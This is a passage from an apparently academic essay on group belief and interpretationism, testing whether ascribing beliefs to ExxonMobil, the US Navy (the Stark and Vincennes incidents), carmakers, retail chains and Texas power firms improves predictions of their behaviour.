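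Insurance against a fall in the price also doesn't show whether a company believes a proposition or only accepts it. Belief comes in degrees, so the insurance could reflect the company's uncertainty, but the company could also have accepted that there is a 30 per cent chance of a fall and bought insurance on that basis. When a group relies on a proposition everywhere and keeps it in line with the evidence, a strict interpretationist has no reason to deny that the group believes it. Cohen and Hakli would still deny it because of what they think belief is, and no further observation of the group would change their minds.

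### What ExxonMobil projected and what it said

ExxonMobil is a good test because its scientists and its public representatives made claims about the same subject over many years. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers from the company. They found 16 distinct global temperature projections, published or circulated between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind twelve of these, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside sources.

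They compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 in most cases. They first compared the rates of warming over time, then warming relative to the change in the heating effect of greenhouse gases. The second comparison kept a wrong guess about future emissions from counting against a good climate model. A projection counted as accurate if it differed from the observed trend by no more than the uncertainties allowed.

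Ten of the 16 projections passed the first comparison and 12 passed the second. Some of the 16 are high and low versions of the same projection. With these grouped, 10 of 12 passed the first comparison and nine of 12 the second, so 63 to 83 per cent proved accurate, depending on the method. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, against 0.19°C in those by academic and government scientists. Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, on which 100 per cent is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming no warming. The company's own models averaged 72 per cent on the first comparison and 75 per cent on the second.

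In public, the company took a different line:

| Subject | The company's scientists | The company in public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether climate models are any good | Used them to make projections about as accurate as those of independent scientists | Chief executive Rex Tillerson called the models "not competent" (2013) |
| The effect of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air rather than 450 | About 1.3°C more warming (1982) | "We do not really know" (Tillerson, 2015) |
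| When human-caused warming would be detectable | Around 2000, give or take five years (documents from 1979 to 1985) | Uncertainties still limit quantitative judgements about the human role (2004) |

Greater caution among the scientists doesn't explain the public doubts. The uncertainty in their projections was about 21 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for independent academics, and the range never included zero human-caused warming. An internal memo from 1988, however, set out a public affairs strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty".

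Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against fossil fuel companies, but the documents are public, so anyone can check their calculations. *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* quotes the defence that the company's understanding developed along with that of the wider scientific community. That is compatible with the finding that the company's projections were about as good as everyone else's.

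At least three interpretations fit this record. The company may have believed that its products were warming the planet and lied about it. It may have had no belief, and accepted one view for research and another for public relations. Or its scientists may have believed in the warming while its executives didn't. The executives had at least heard about it, since a scientist briefed the management committee in 1977 and the 1982 projection went to managers throughout the company.

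To choose between these interpretations, we would need to know what the company did when a mistake about the climate would have cost it money. Supran and colleagues compared the projections with public statements, not with engineering or investment decisions. Their closest evidence about such decisions is the 1982 projection, which they trace to forecasting work for the Corporate Planning Department. So the company wanted the projection for planning as well as science, but this doesn't show that any investment depended on it.

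Engineering decisions would be informative only if we knew their costs and benefits. Suppose raising the deck of an offshore platform costs $10 million and would prevent $200 million of damage if the sea rises as projected. Raising the deck is worthwhile if the chance of that rise is more than 5 per cent, so a company that did it would show that it took the projection seriously, but not that it believed the projection. A stronger test would be building an Arctic port that costs $100 million and brings in $150 million if the ice retreats, but nothing otherwise. Building the port makes sense only if the chance of retreat is above 67 per cent.

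We could learn much less from spending on new oil fields. Most of the harm from warming falls on other people, so a company that was certain of warming might still drill if it expected governments to let it sell the oil. Five of the company's own studies were relevant to that expectation, because they estimated how much carbon the world could emit while limiting warming. Their estimates were consistent with current ones. As far as Supran and colleagues know, the company never warned its investors about this limit.

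### How to tell when a group is lying

Anyone who says ExxonMobil lied assumes that it had a belief. *When do groups know*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, makes this point about BP, which said the chemicals it used to disperse oil after the Gulf of Mexico spill were safe. If that was a lie, BP must have believed they were unsafe.

In an article for Oxford University Press, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that an adequate theory of group belief must let us distinguish a group's statement of its belief from a lie. In her example, the directors of Philip Morris all believe that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, they jointly accept the opposite as the company's official position and advertise it. If joint acceptance were enough for group belief, the company would believe its own advertisements and wouldn't be lying.

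Lackey also describes a version of the BP case in which the executives agree to say that the chemicals are safe without caring whether this is true. Philosophers follow Harry Frankfurt in calling this bullshit rather than lying. No hidden belief contradicts the statement, so we can't defend the theory by appealing to one.

De Ridder tries to repair Gilbert's theory by adding that the operative members must believe the procedure they used to reach the group's view was likely to give a true answer on that occasion. The Philip Morris directors knew their procedure wasn't, so the company didn't believe what it advertised. A referee suggested a harder case, in which the directors want to hide the risk of heart disease and decide to adopt the opinion of a respected academic who doubts that risk. De Ridder says the company believes him only if the directors think his testimony outweighs their own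 evidence.

This repair allows fewer divergence cases, because anyone who trusts a procedure is under pressure to believe its results. It also means that a hiring committee that settles on everyone's second choice believes she is the best candidate only if its members thought the vote would identify the best candidate. If they voted just to avoid a quarrel, they formed no group belief. Faria goes further and holds that divergence cases show only group acceptance.

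*Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) reports that Lackey's own theory sets two conditions for group belief. A significant percentage of the operative members must hold the belief, and their combined grounds for it must not be substantively incoherent. On this theory, Philip Morris believed that smoking was dangerous. Whether ExxonMobil believed in global warming depends on what its executives thought, which a record of what their scientists told them doesn't settle. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Epistemology of Groups*, Lackey holds that we can authorise others to speak for us, and therefore to lie for us, but not to believe for us. ExxonMobil's scientists therefore couldn't believe in global warming on its behalf.

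Lackey's examples are less of a problem for Tollefsen, who doesn't identify a group's belief with its official position. She can treat Philip Morris's advertisements as lies, just as an interpreter would treat Brown and Williamson's denials as lies. Looking at everything a company does may also help tell lies from bullshit. A company that didn't care about the truth would have little use for accurate forecasts, and ExxonMobil's scientists modelled the climate for two decades. That suggests somebody in the company wanted to know the truth, although the people who wrote its press releases may not have cared.

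### Two committees, one set of members

Even if we know that a group has some attitude, behaviour may not show which group has it. Gilbert's dress-code and telephone committees had the same members, but we could tell them apart by their jobs. Strohmaier constructs a case in which we can't tell the groups apart by their outward behaviour, and uses it to argue for functionalism over interpretationism.

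A philosophy department fills its committees by drawing names from an urn, and the same five people end up on the teaching committee and the public engagement committee. Strohmaier counts a member's action as the group's outward behaviour only if it involves someone or something outside the group. For example, sorting books is outward behaviour for a library team, but discussing how to sort them isn't. Since the two committees have the same members, they have the same outward behaviour.

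Suppose the same five people make up both the teaching committee and another committee. If they send out advice on teaching, they may sign it as the teaching committee. But if the teaching committee decides to hide alarm clocks around the department as a prank, an outsider who sees the five hiding the clocks can't tell which committee intended it. An interpretationist can answer that the committees have different dispositions, because the members would say which committee was responsible if someone pressed them.

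Strohmaier therefore designs a case in which the dispositions don't help either. Each committee can dissolve itself or the other just by intending to. At a joint meeting, a member announces that each committee will intend to dissolve itself if a coin lands heads, or to dissolve the other committee if it lands tails. The coin lands heads, and both committees cease to exist at once.

Both committees would also have disappeared if the coin had landed tails. Nobody could have learned their intentions by questioning them beforehand, because the coin hadn't landed, and afterwards there were no committees to question. Yet the five people at the meeting know which way it landed. Strohmaier concludes that each committee had a definite intention that outward behaviour can't reveal.

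Strohmaier considers four replies. An interpretationist might say that there was only one group, but the teaching committee had duties the other committee lacked, and one thing can't both have and lack the same duties. Another reply is that the committees formed no intentions. Strohmaier answers that they are ordinary committees that behave rationally and can speak for themselves, so if they don't have intentions, hardly any groups do.

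A more promising reply is that there is no fact about which committee intended what. Dennett already accepts this kind of indeterminacy when two interpretations predict equally well. Strohmaier objects that the members all remember the meeting and would tell the same story. But they remember a coin toss and an announcement, and an interpretationist can accept that these happened without accepting that they gave the committees different intentions. The proviso about added predictive power supports this reply, because we can predict what the former members will say from the fact that they saw the coin land, and knowing the committees' intentions would not improve the prediction.

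The remaining reply is that the announcement itself was outward behaviour. Strohmaier thinks that if we count what members say to each other in meetings as the group's outward behaviour, interpretationism about groups hardly differs from functionalism. For an individual, however, outward behaviour is roughly whatever the person does outside the skull, including talking to himself in an empty room. An interpretationist could draw a similar boundary for groups, counting a formal declaration in the group's name as its behaviour but not the discussion that led to it. This would still differ from functionalism, which is also concerned with how the group reached its decision.

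The example threatens the principle that outward behaviour always settles what a group thinks. It matters less for navies and large companies, which rarely share all their members with another organisation and usually sign their orders. The nearest real cases are probably subsidiaries with the same directors, but these usually have separate bank accounts, so we can often tell which one acted by seeing which one paid.

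### Functionalist theories of group minds

Functionalists can settle the committee case by looking at what happened inside the meeting. The idea that a group's inner workings could amount to a mind goes back at least to 1978, when Ned Block imagined the population of China organised to work like a brain. He meant the example as an objection to functionalism. In "Group Minds" (1986), D. H. M. Brooks accepted that a city could be the functional equivalent of a brain.

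Bryce Huebner's *Macrocognition* (2014), a recent defence of the view, argues that the causal roles of beliefs and desires are rather demanding but that some groups have states that play them. Brian Epstein is also a functionalist, but he holds that whether a group is an agent depends on what kind of group it is. On his view, a particular committee would be an agent because committees in general are, not because of anything special about its own members or history.

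Strohmaier suggests that a functionalist could tell the two committees' intentions apart by counting a state as an agent's intention only if it has the right causal connection to the agent's representation of itself. The five members think of themselves sometimes as the teaching committee and sometimes as the public engagement committee, and each intention is connected to one of these self-representations. The definition can't mention members, because it also has to apply to individuals, whose self-representations are states of the brain. Strohmaier admits that functionalists would need independent reasons for requiring the causal connection, and he offers it as just one option.

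Leffler (2023), in *Desire, disagreement, and corporate mental states*, argues that neither theory can show that groups have minds of their own. Leffler defends the usual view that beliefs represent the world, desires motivate action, and no basic state does both. But the best account of groups such as fire brigades, Leffler argues, would need states that do both, so groups have no mental states beyond those of their members. An alarm, for example, might both register a fire and send out the crew. A defender of group minds could reply that the alarm leads to action only because of the brigade's standing orders. If new orders told the crew to wait for a second alarm, the first would still register the fire without sending anyone out, which suggests that the two functions are separate.

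Functionalists and interpretationists would also use ExxonMobil's documents differently. On Strohmaier's definition, a confidential memo from a scientist to a manager is part of the company's inner workings, while a published paper is outward behaviour. Seven of the 12 documents that contain the projections are internal memos. A strict interpretationist can treat these memos only as clues to how the company was likely to behave. To a functionalist, they may record the company's beliefs, but only if the states they record also played the right role in its decisions. To check this, a functionalist would want to see whether the projections led anyone to change the company's appraisals of particular fields and pipelines.

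## Naval records: rules of engagement and what ships did

Naval inquiries are better evidence of why an organisation acted than ExxonMobil's documents, which don't show whether its climate projections ever guided a decision. Naval investigators try to reconstruct, often minute by minute, what a crew knew and why it fired or held back. We can also use their inquiries to test Tollefsen's Navy example, in which we make sense of gunfire by reading the Navy's rules of engagement.

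### How much the rules leave to judgement

According to Just Security, the US military first published standing rules of engagement in 1994 and last updated them in 2005. The U.S. Department of Defense (2023) has released the 2005 version with many passages blacked out. Under these rules, commanders have both a right and an obligation to defend their units against two things:

- **A hostile act** is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property it has chosen to protect. It includes using force to obstruct the forces' mission.
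- **Hostile intent** is the threat of imminent force of this kind.

Whether force is imminent depends on "all facts and circumstances known to US forces at the time". People at any level of command may make this judgement, and "imminent" need not mean immediate. At sea, commanders must use their "best judgment", drawing on intelligence, politics and what they know of the other side's technology. The rules include examples of behaviour that might show hostile intent, with a warning that no list will cover every case. The censor has removed almost all the examples. One survives only as far as "Missile capable aircraft may display hostile intent when".

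An outsider can't tell from the rules of engagement alone when the Navy will shoot. Even a commander who sees hostile intent has some choice, because the ship should first warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw when time permits.

The rules leave much less to judgement once the authorities have declared a force hostile. Ships may then attack it on sight, whatever it is doing. According to the Operational Law Handbook's *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a guide for military lawyers, the basis for attack "shifts from conduct to status". We may be able to predict an attack on a declared enemy from the design stance, knowing only that the ship will recognise the enemy and follow orders. In other encounters we need the intentional stance, because we have to work out what someone will conclude about a stranger's intentions.

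That someone is usually the commander, which fits Backes's view that we are really predicting officers. But the Operational Law Handbook also supports Tollefsen's idea that the rules express the organisation's point of view. The rules combine national policy, mission needs and the law, partly so that commanders who can't reach their superiors will still act on national policy. For example, a captain who wants to fire may have to hold back because the government wants to avoid escalation, so predicting what the captain will do requires knowing what the government wants.

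### The Stark

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. They killed 37 sailors, and the Stark never fired a weapon. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation, which the U.S. Department of the Navy (2018) has released in censored form, quotes the regional rules then in force. Crews were to ask potentially hostile aircraft to identify themselves, repeat the request until they got a satisfactory answer, and step up their warnings if they didn't. The rules also included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

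Sharp's team reconstructed the last eight minutes:

- **21:01** A radar operator starts tracking the fighter continuously.
- **21:03** With the fighter 43 nautical miles away, the operator asks to send the standard warning. The tactical action officer, who is running the ship's defences, answers "No, wait".
- **21:05** The fighter turns towards the Stark from about 32 miles away. Nobody notices.
- **21:07** The fighter fires its first missile. The officer now notices the turn, sends for the captain and orders a warning.
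- **21:08** The operator twice asks the fighter to identify itself. It fires again.
- **21:09** Both missiles hit.

Anyone predicting from the rules would have expected the Stark to challenge the fighter early and prepare to defend itself as the plane came closer. So would anyone who asked what a rational navy would do, because a radio call takes little effort, an Exocet has a range of about 38 miles, and intelligence officers had warned the ship about indiscriminate attacks. Neither could have confidently predicted that the Stark would shoot, since the same officers thought a deliberate attack on an American ship unlikely, but both would have expected a challenge several minutes before it came. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports that Sharp concluded the ship's weapons, properly used, could have defended it without its having to take the first hit.

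The crew assumed the fighter would fly harmlessly past, and they were getting ready to collect data for the report they would have to file afterwards. That assumption explains nearly everything they did. But the fighter's turn was visible on the Stark's radar, so a forecaster who followed Dennett's rule of ascribing the truths available to a system would have ascribed the opposite belief. The much cruder method of expecting the ship to go on as before would have done better. The Stark had never locked its fire-control radar onto an aircraft since joining the force in the Gulf, and predicting that it still wouldn't would have been right until the last minute.

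### The Vincennes

Four days after the attack, The Press' *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (1987) reported that Admiral Bernsen said his ships were on heightened alert but the rules of engagement hadn't changed. Someone who read only the rules would have missed the heightened alert, but could have predicted it by asking what a navy that had just lost 37 sailors would now think about approaching aircraft. The Navy later revised the rules to emphasise that commanders didn't have to wait until someone shot at them. This is some of the better evidence for treating the Navy itself as an agent, because the attack on one ship changed how others prepared. Backes could answer that every captain in the Gulf had heard about the Stark and could draw the lesson personally.

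On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The main source is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

By this account, the rules were a good predictor of what the ship did earlier that morning. Iranian gunboats fired at the Vincennes's helicopter, which was a hostile act, and two boats later turned towards the American ships. The Vincennes's captain, Will Rogers, asked for permission to fire. His superiors made him check that the boats weren't leaving, then agreed, and he opened fire.

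The airliner took off four minutes later, from an airport that Iran's air force also used. When it crossed the coast, a crewman labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". Another crewman then picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced an F-14. The code may have come from a military aircraft still on the ground. The airliner didn't answer repeated warnings. Rogers told his superior that he would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. It kept coming, but he waited because his crew had detected no radar signals from it. An officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard. He fired when it was about 10 miles away.

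Fogarty's team compared the crew's account with the ship's data tapes:

| | What the crew reported | What the ship's system recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altitude at firing | 7,800 feet and falling | About 12,950 feet and rising |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Identification code | One associated with Iranian F-14s | Only the code the airport had assigned to the flight |
| Path | Turning to attack | Inside its assigned airway |

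Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation for the mistaken reports. Under stress, people who are sure an attack is coming may reject information that doesn't fit.

The rules and the rational-agent assumption both made it likely that Rogers would fire, given what his crew told him, but unlikely given what the ship's system recorded. Dennett's rule supports the forecast that he wouldn't fire, because the correct altitude was on the consoles and the crew had a timetable that listed the flight. The rule therefore failed for both ships. The Stark's radar showed a threat that its crew didn't recognise, whereas the Vincennes's system showed a harmless climb that its crew reported as a dive. A forecaster who assumed that a ship believes whatever its instruments record would have been wrong both times. To do better, the forecaster would have had to follow who told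 what to whom, and so predict the crew as well as the ship.

The rational-agent assumption also doesn't specify how sure a captain has to be before firing. Suppose that shooting always stops an attack, that a successful attack would kill 37 sailors, as on the Stark, and that shooting down an airliner would kill 290 people. A navy that valued every life equally would fire only if it were more than 89 per cent sure of an attack. If it gave its own sailors' lives ten times as much weight, the threshold would fall to 44 per cent. Under the rules for the Gulf, a captain's primary responsibility was to defend the ship, which suggests a lower threshold, but the published portions give no figure. If the evidence made an attack 60 per cent likely, a forecaster could defend predicting either that the captain would fire or that the captain would not.

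Even with the tapes and the testimony, senior officers disagreed about which beliefs explained the shot. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been decisive. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was. Crowe also thought the F-14 report made little difference, because without it the aircraft would still have been labelled "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

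If Crowe was right, the crew only had to accept as a basis for action that the aircraft was hostile, not believe it, and that is roughly what "assumed" means on such a label. However, more than nine hours after the shooting, the Vincennes was still reporting that it had shot down a descending F-14. That looks more like belief, because the crew no longer needed the assumption to defend the ship. But they had a reason to defend what they had done, so the report isn't conclusive.

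### Two ships, one aircraft

The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked the same aircraft. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes how the frigate's captain, David Carlson, had his crew radio warnings and then point the ship's missile radar at the aircraft. A military pilot would probably have reacted, but this pilot didn't. Carlson told Fogarty's team that he had judged the aircraft not to be a threat. He cited its distance from the Sides at its closest approach, the F-14's ability to attack ships, the lack of radar signals and past experience. He then turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane.

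According to the U.S. Naval Institute, electronics specialists on Carlson's ship had correctly identified the aircraft as a commercial airliner, but Carlson didn't learn this until minutes after it crashed. Two crew members recalled telling the ship's tactical action officer that it was a civilian flight, but he didn't recall hearing it.

If we go by the chain of command, the Navy believed that an F-14 was attacking. The Vincennes had orders to take tactical control of the Sides, and the admiral in charge agreed with Rogers's plan to fire. The Navy's official reports fit this interpretation and show the belief changing with the evidence. About half an hour after the shooting, the admiral's staff confirmed that the Vincennes had shot down an F-14. Seven hours later they called it a "probable" F-14 and noted that an airliner was overdue in Dubai.

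The belief that a fighter was attacking predicts only the Vincennes's behaviour. If the whole Navy had held it, we would not expect the captain of the Sides, a nearby warship, to turn to something else. We predict better by ascribing different views to the two ships. For decisions made within minutes, an individual ship therefore seems a better candidate for having beliefs than the whole Navy. The Navy is a stronger candidate over months, when it revises its rules and decides where to send its ships.

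Another way to decide what the Navy knew is to combine what all its members knew, as the court did with the Bank of New England. The rules refer to facts "known to US forces", and the specialists on the Sides belonged to those forces, so a literal reading would mean that the Navy knew it was shooting at an airliner. That reading predicts the Navy's behaviour badly, because nobody would expect a navy with that knowledge to fire. It makes more sense as a standard for how well ships should share information.

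Carlson's own explanation concerned the Vincennes in particular. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reports that he criticised the ship publicly in 1989, saying that its aggressive behaviour had earned it the nickname "Robo Cruiser". If the ship had this reputation beforehand, an officer who knew the captains might have been better at predicting which of them would fire than someone who reasoned only about the Navy. That would support Backes. But the two captains might have reached different conclusions even if they were equally cautious, because they faced different situations. Rogers was in a gun battle and an aircraft was heading towards his ship, while Carlson's ship was neither under attack nor in the aircraft's path.

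### The quarantine of Cuba

In October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy ordered the Navy to stop ships carrying weapons there. He called the operation a quarantine because announcing a blockade would have been a more aggressive act. The naval operations were the same under either name (U.S. Naval Institute, 1987). The choice of name mattered for predicting the Soviet response, because "quarantine" left Moscow more room to back down, but not for predicting what the ships would do.

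Kennedy's proclamation allowed the Navy to stop and search ships bound for Cuba, but to use force only in self-defence or if a ship refused to obey. A forecaster who relied on the proclamation would have expected the Navy to inspect ships and fire only at those that refused. The same forecast follows from assuming that the government was rational, wanted the missiles removed and feared a war. That forecast was broadly right about surface ships. Soviet ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back, and the Navy boarded a freighter without firing. But because no ship tried to force its way through, nobody learned whether the Navy would have fired on one that did.

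The crisis became the standard example in debates about how to explain what governments do, largely because of the political scientist Graham Allison. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, set out three models, which he developed in his 1971 book *Essence of Decision*:

- **Rational policy.** The government is a single agent that chooses the best means to its goals.
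- **Organisational process.** What the government does is the output of large organisations following their routines.
- **Bureaucratic politics.** What the government does results from bargaining among officials who want different things.

To use the rational-policy model is to take the intentional stance towards the government. The organisational model is close to the design stance. To use the bureaucratic model, we have to interpret individual officials, as Backes thinks we always do.

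*The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962* contains a rational-policy account of the quarantine. Kennedy thought the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could retreat and should be given a way to do it, so he began with pressure rather than an air strike. He knew that even a blockade might make retreat harder by putting Khrushchev's prestige at stake.

The organisational model better explains the Navy's treatment of Soviet submarines. A government anxious to avoid war should have been wary of cornering them, but the Navy pursued them aggressively. Defense.info's *Crisis Management and Decision-Making* summarises Allison's later explanation, written with Philip Zelikow, that the Navy had a culture of autonomy and its own procedures for radio silence and hunting submarines, so the White House couldn't fully control its encounters with Soviet forces. Someone who knew those procedures would have predicted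 the pursuit better than someone who knew only what Kennedy wanted. Still, hunting submarines also makes sense for a rational navy that wants to protect its ships, so the pursuit is evidence against treating the whole government as one agent, but not clearly against treating the Navy as one.

Allison's book also described the Navy as resisting an order from Kennedy to move the quarantine line closer to Cuba. Researchers who later studied declassified naval records disputed this and concluded that the Navy hadn't defied him. The correction removes a striking example of naval officers following routine over a president's orders, but it doesn't affect the evidence from the submarine hunt. It also means that someone who expected the Navy to obey would have predicted the line's position well.

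Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the internal logic of Allison's three models and concluded that all three needed substantial reformulation. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare include the familiar objection that suitable goals and beliefs can make any outcome look rational, and the further objection that any outcome could be a compromise among several rational agents. The submarine hunt looks irrational for the government but rational for the Navy, so a forecaster has to name the agent in advance, as well as its goals and beliefs.

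### The encounters nobody investigated

The Gulf inquiries were held because something had gone badly wrong. Between 2 June and 2 July 1988, American ships in the Gulf region issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to commercial aircraft. Fogarty's team gave these figures as background and mentioned no shots at any of the aircraft. If there were none, someone who always predicted that the ship wouldn't fire would have been right 150 times before being wrong about Flight 655, a success rate of more than 99 per cent without ascribing a belief to anyone.

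So we can't use either the disasters or the quiet month to measure how much predictive power the intentional stance adds. The disasters are too few, and investigators chose them for their outcomes. The quiet month varied so little that a forecaster could do well by giving the same answer every time. A fair test would need many encounters, including some in which ships fired, and forecasts written down beforehand. We could then compare predictions based on the rules, on the Navy's aims and evidence, on the individual captains and on past frequencies.

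Hindsight also makes the existing cases look easier to predict than they were. Intelligence officers had warned the Stark about the danger of indiscriminate attacks, and the Vincennes about a possible attack over the Fourth of July weekend. The warning helps to explain why the Vincennes fired, but the Stark's crew had also been warned and did not fire. If the Stark had shot down the Iraqi fighter, we would probably cite its warning as the reason.

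The evidence of the crews' beliefs also comes largely from what they later told inquiries that could end their careers. The Navy allowed the Stark's captain and tactical action officer to resign without facing courts martial. Even honest witnesses may have been wrong about what they had believed. One man on the Vincennes said he couldn't get the figure of 7,800 feet out of his mind. In the ship's data, the aircraft climbed through that altitude while still more than 25 miles away and returned to it only after the missiles had hit.

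## Market and electoral data on firms and parties

Companies set prices and submit bids every day, whereas navies rarely fire, so economists can compare thousands of ordinary decisions with what a profit-maximising firm would have done. Political scientists also have large records of what parties promised and what they did in office.

### Petrol prices and car discounts

Economists have tested a prediction similar to Tollefsen's forecast that Ford will discount its large vehicles when petrol prices rise. Langer and Miller (2013), in *Automakers' Short-Run Responses to Changing Gasoline Prices*, used a database of the cash incentives that car makers offered between 2003 and 2006. On average, the makers offset 40 per cent of the change in relative fuel costs between vehicles. So if a rise in petrol prices added $2,000 more to one vehicle's expected fuel bill than to another's, the first vehicle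 would typically become about $800 cheaper relative to the second.

Langer and Miller (2008) describe the method in an earlier version of the study, *Automobile Prices, Gasoline Prices, and Consumer Demand for Fuel Economy*. It covers 681 vehicles from General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and Toyota, counting each model year separately. For each week and each of five US regions, they subtracted the average incentive from a vehicle's list price and compared the result with its fuel cost per mile. They also calculated the fuel costs of competing vehicles, giving the most weight to the most similar ones. They used a statistical model that controlled for fixed differences between vehicles, weeks and regions to test whether the prices of less and more efficient vehicles diverged when petrol prices changed.

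They derived the expected pattern by assuming that each maker maximises its short-run profits. A vehicle's price should fall when its own fuel cost rises, because buyers have more to pay for petrol, and rise when its rivals' fuel costs rise, because some of their buyers will switch. The first effect should be larger. Taken together, the four makers fit this pattern. According to the estimates, a $1 rise in the price of a gallon of petrol lowers the price of a 15 mpg vehicle that competes with 20 mpg vehicles by about $1,160, and raises the price of a 40 mpg vehicle that competes with 25 mpg vehicles by about $650. The price of the 2006 Toyota Prius, a hybrid, went up by an estimated $998.

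Hybrid prices are good evidence that attributing beliefs and goals to carmakers adds predictive power. Someone who knew only that discounts tend to follow petrol-price rises would have expected hybrids to get cheaper too. Asking what a maker that wanted profits and understood its customers would do helps predict hybrid prices correctly.

The theory is much less precise about the size of the response. Suppose a monopolist sells q = a − b(p + x) vehicles, where p is the price, x is the fuel cost and each vehicle costs c to make. Its profit, (p − c)q, is highest when p = (a/b + c − x)/2, so it cuts its price by 50 cents for every extra dollar of fuel. A maker with competitors could offset any share of a vehicle's own fuel cost, from none to all, and still fit the theory, so the 40 per cent figure is only a weak test of it.

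Ford itself fits the forecast less well than the four makers do together. Langer and Miller estimated what would happen to a vehicle with average fuel economy for its type, facing average competition, ten weeks after petrol rose by $1:

| Maker | Average car | Average SUV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General Motors | −$1,495 | −$831 |
| Ford | −$2,767 | −$612 |
| Toyota | −$1,673 | −$1,422 |
| Chrysler | −$21 | −$72 |

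Ford cut the price of its average car by more than four times as much as that of its average SUV. A forecaster who expected discounts mainly on large vehicles would have been wrong. The comparison between cars and SUVs is fairly rough, though, because the method relies on differences among vehicles of the same type. Among Ford's SUVs, the less fuel-efficient ones got bigger price cuts and the hybrids became more expensive, as the theory predicts.

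Chrysler hardly responded, and the estimates for its SUVs had the opposite signs to those the theory requires. Langer and Miller found this puzzling but were reluctant to conclude that Chrysler was making a mistake. Its customers might have cared less about fuel, or it might have adjusted its prices without using incentives. Either explanation could be true, but both were proposed after the results were known, so the forecast still failed.

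A maker could also produce the right pattern without any view about petrol, by discounting whatever dealers fail to sell. Langer and Miller checked this by adding figures on unsold stock to their analysis for 500 vehicles from the three American makers. The link between fuel costs and vehicle prices hardly changed, and they inferred that makers respond before stocks build up. The stock figures were monthly and could have missed a quick build-up, but the result suggests that makers follow petrol prices and know how these affect demand.

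Discounts are also only part of the response. In *The Response of Prices, Sales, and Output to Temporary Changes in Demand*, Adam Copeland and George Hall studied how American car makers react to sudden changes in demand, such as the one after the Ford Explorer tyre recall of 2000. They found that sales change at once, prices gradually and production only after a delay. After a large enough shock, the total production response is about ten times the total price response, so someone who predicted only that Ford would offer discounts would have missed most of what it did.

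### One price in every store

Supermarkets fit the rational-agent assumption less well. Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow's *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019) found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, although local incomes and competition vary widely.

Suppose a product costs a chain $2. A 1 per cent price rise cuts sales by 3 per cent in a poor neighbourhood and by 2 per cent in a rich one. If those percentages hold at every price, the most profitable prices are $3 in the poor neighbourhood and $4 in the rich one. DellaVigna and Gentzkow used sales records to estimate how strongly shoppers at each store react to prices. They calculated that the median chain gives up about $16 million in profit a year by not varying prices between stores.

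The price of cereal in one branch of a chain is a better guide to its price in another branch than a calculation of what a rational store would charge. The rational-agent assumption does better with whole chains, since the differences in average prices between chains were broadly what profit-maximising would produce. As with the Navy and its ships, the forecast depends on whether we treat the whole or the part as the agent. Kim and Navarrete (2026), in *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?*, found that uniform pricing varies across products even within a food category, so another branch's price will be a better guide for some products than for others.

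People in the industry often told DellaVigna and Gentzkow that uniform prices came from managerial inertia or from concern for the brand. A chain that keeps its prices uniform because it expects customers to resent paying more than people across town is acting on a view about its customers, while a chain that does so from inertia needs no such view. We could tell the two apart by looking at products whose prices customers never compare between stores, since a chain that worried only about its brand would have no reason to keep those prices uniform.

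### Electricity bids in Texas

Economists need to know a firm's costs to measure how far it falls short of maximum profit, but most firms keep their costs secret. Electricity is an exception, because the fuel efficiency of power stations is public. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, used this information to study the auction that balanced supply and demand for electricity in Texas at short notice. The auction handled only 2 to 5 per cent of the state's power. For each hour, a generating firm stated how much it would raise or cut its planned output at various prices. The grid operator then found the price at which the offers met the need, and every transaction took place at that price.

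Hortaçsu and Puller looked at weekday evenings between September 2001 and January 2003 when the transmission lines weren't congested. For each firm, they calculated which bid would have earned the most, given its costs and what everyone else bid. A firm scored zero if it earned no more than it would have by staying out of the auction, and 100 per cent if it earned as much as it possibly could. Some of the results were:

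| Firm | Most it could have gained per hour | Share it achieved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliant | $4,333 | 79% |
| TXU | $3,159 | 39% |
| Central Power and Light | $2,407 | 8% |
| Guadalupe Power Partners | $2,380 | 6% |
| City of Bryan | $488 | 45% |

Of the 35 firms, 26 achieved less than 30 per cent, and two would have earned more by staying out. Firms usually erred by asking too much for their power. On one day in May 2002, Guadalupe could generate extra power for $28 a megawatt-hour but offered none until the price reached $33. It also wouldn't cut its output and buy cheaper power until the price fell to $11. Firms with more at stake generally did better, although Bryan, a small municipal utility, did well and Central Power and Light, a large company, did badly.

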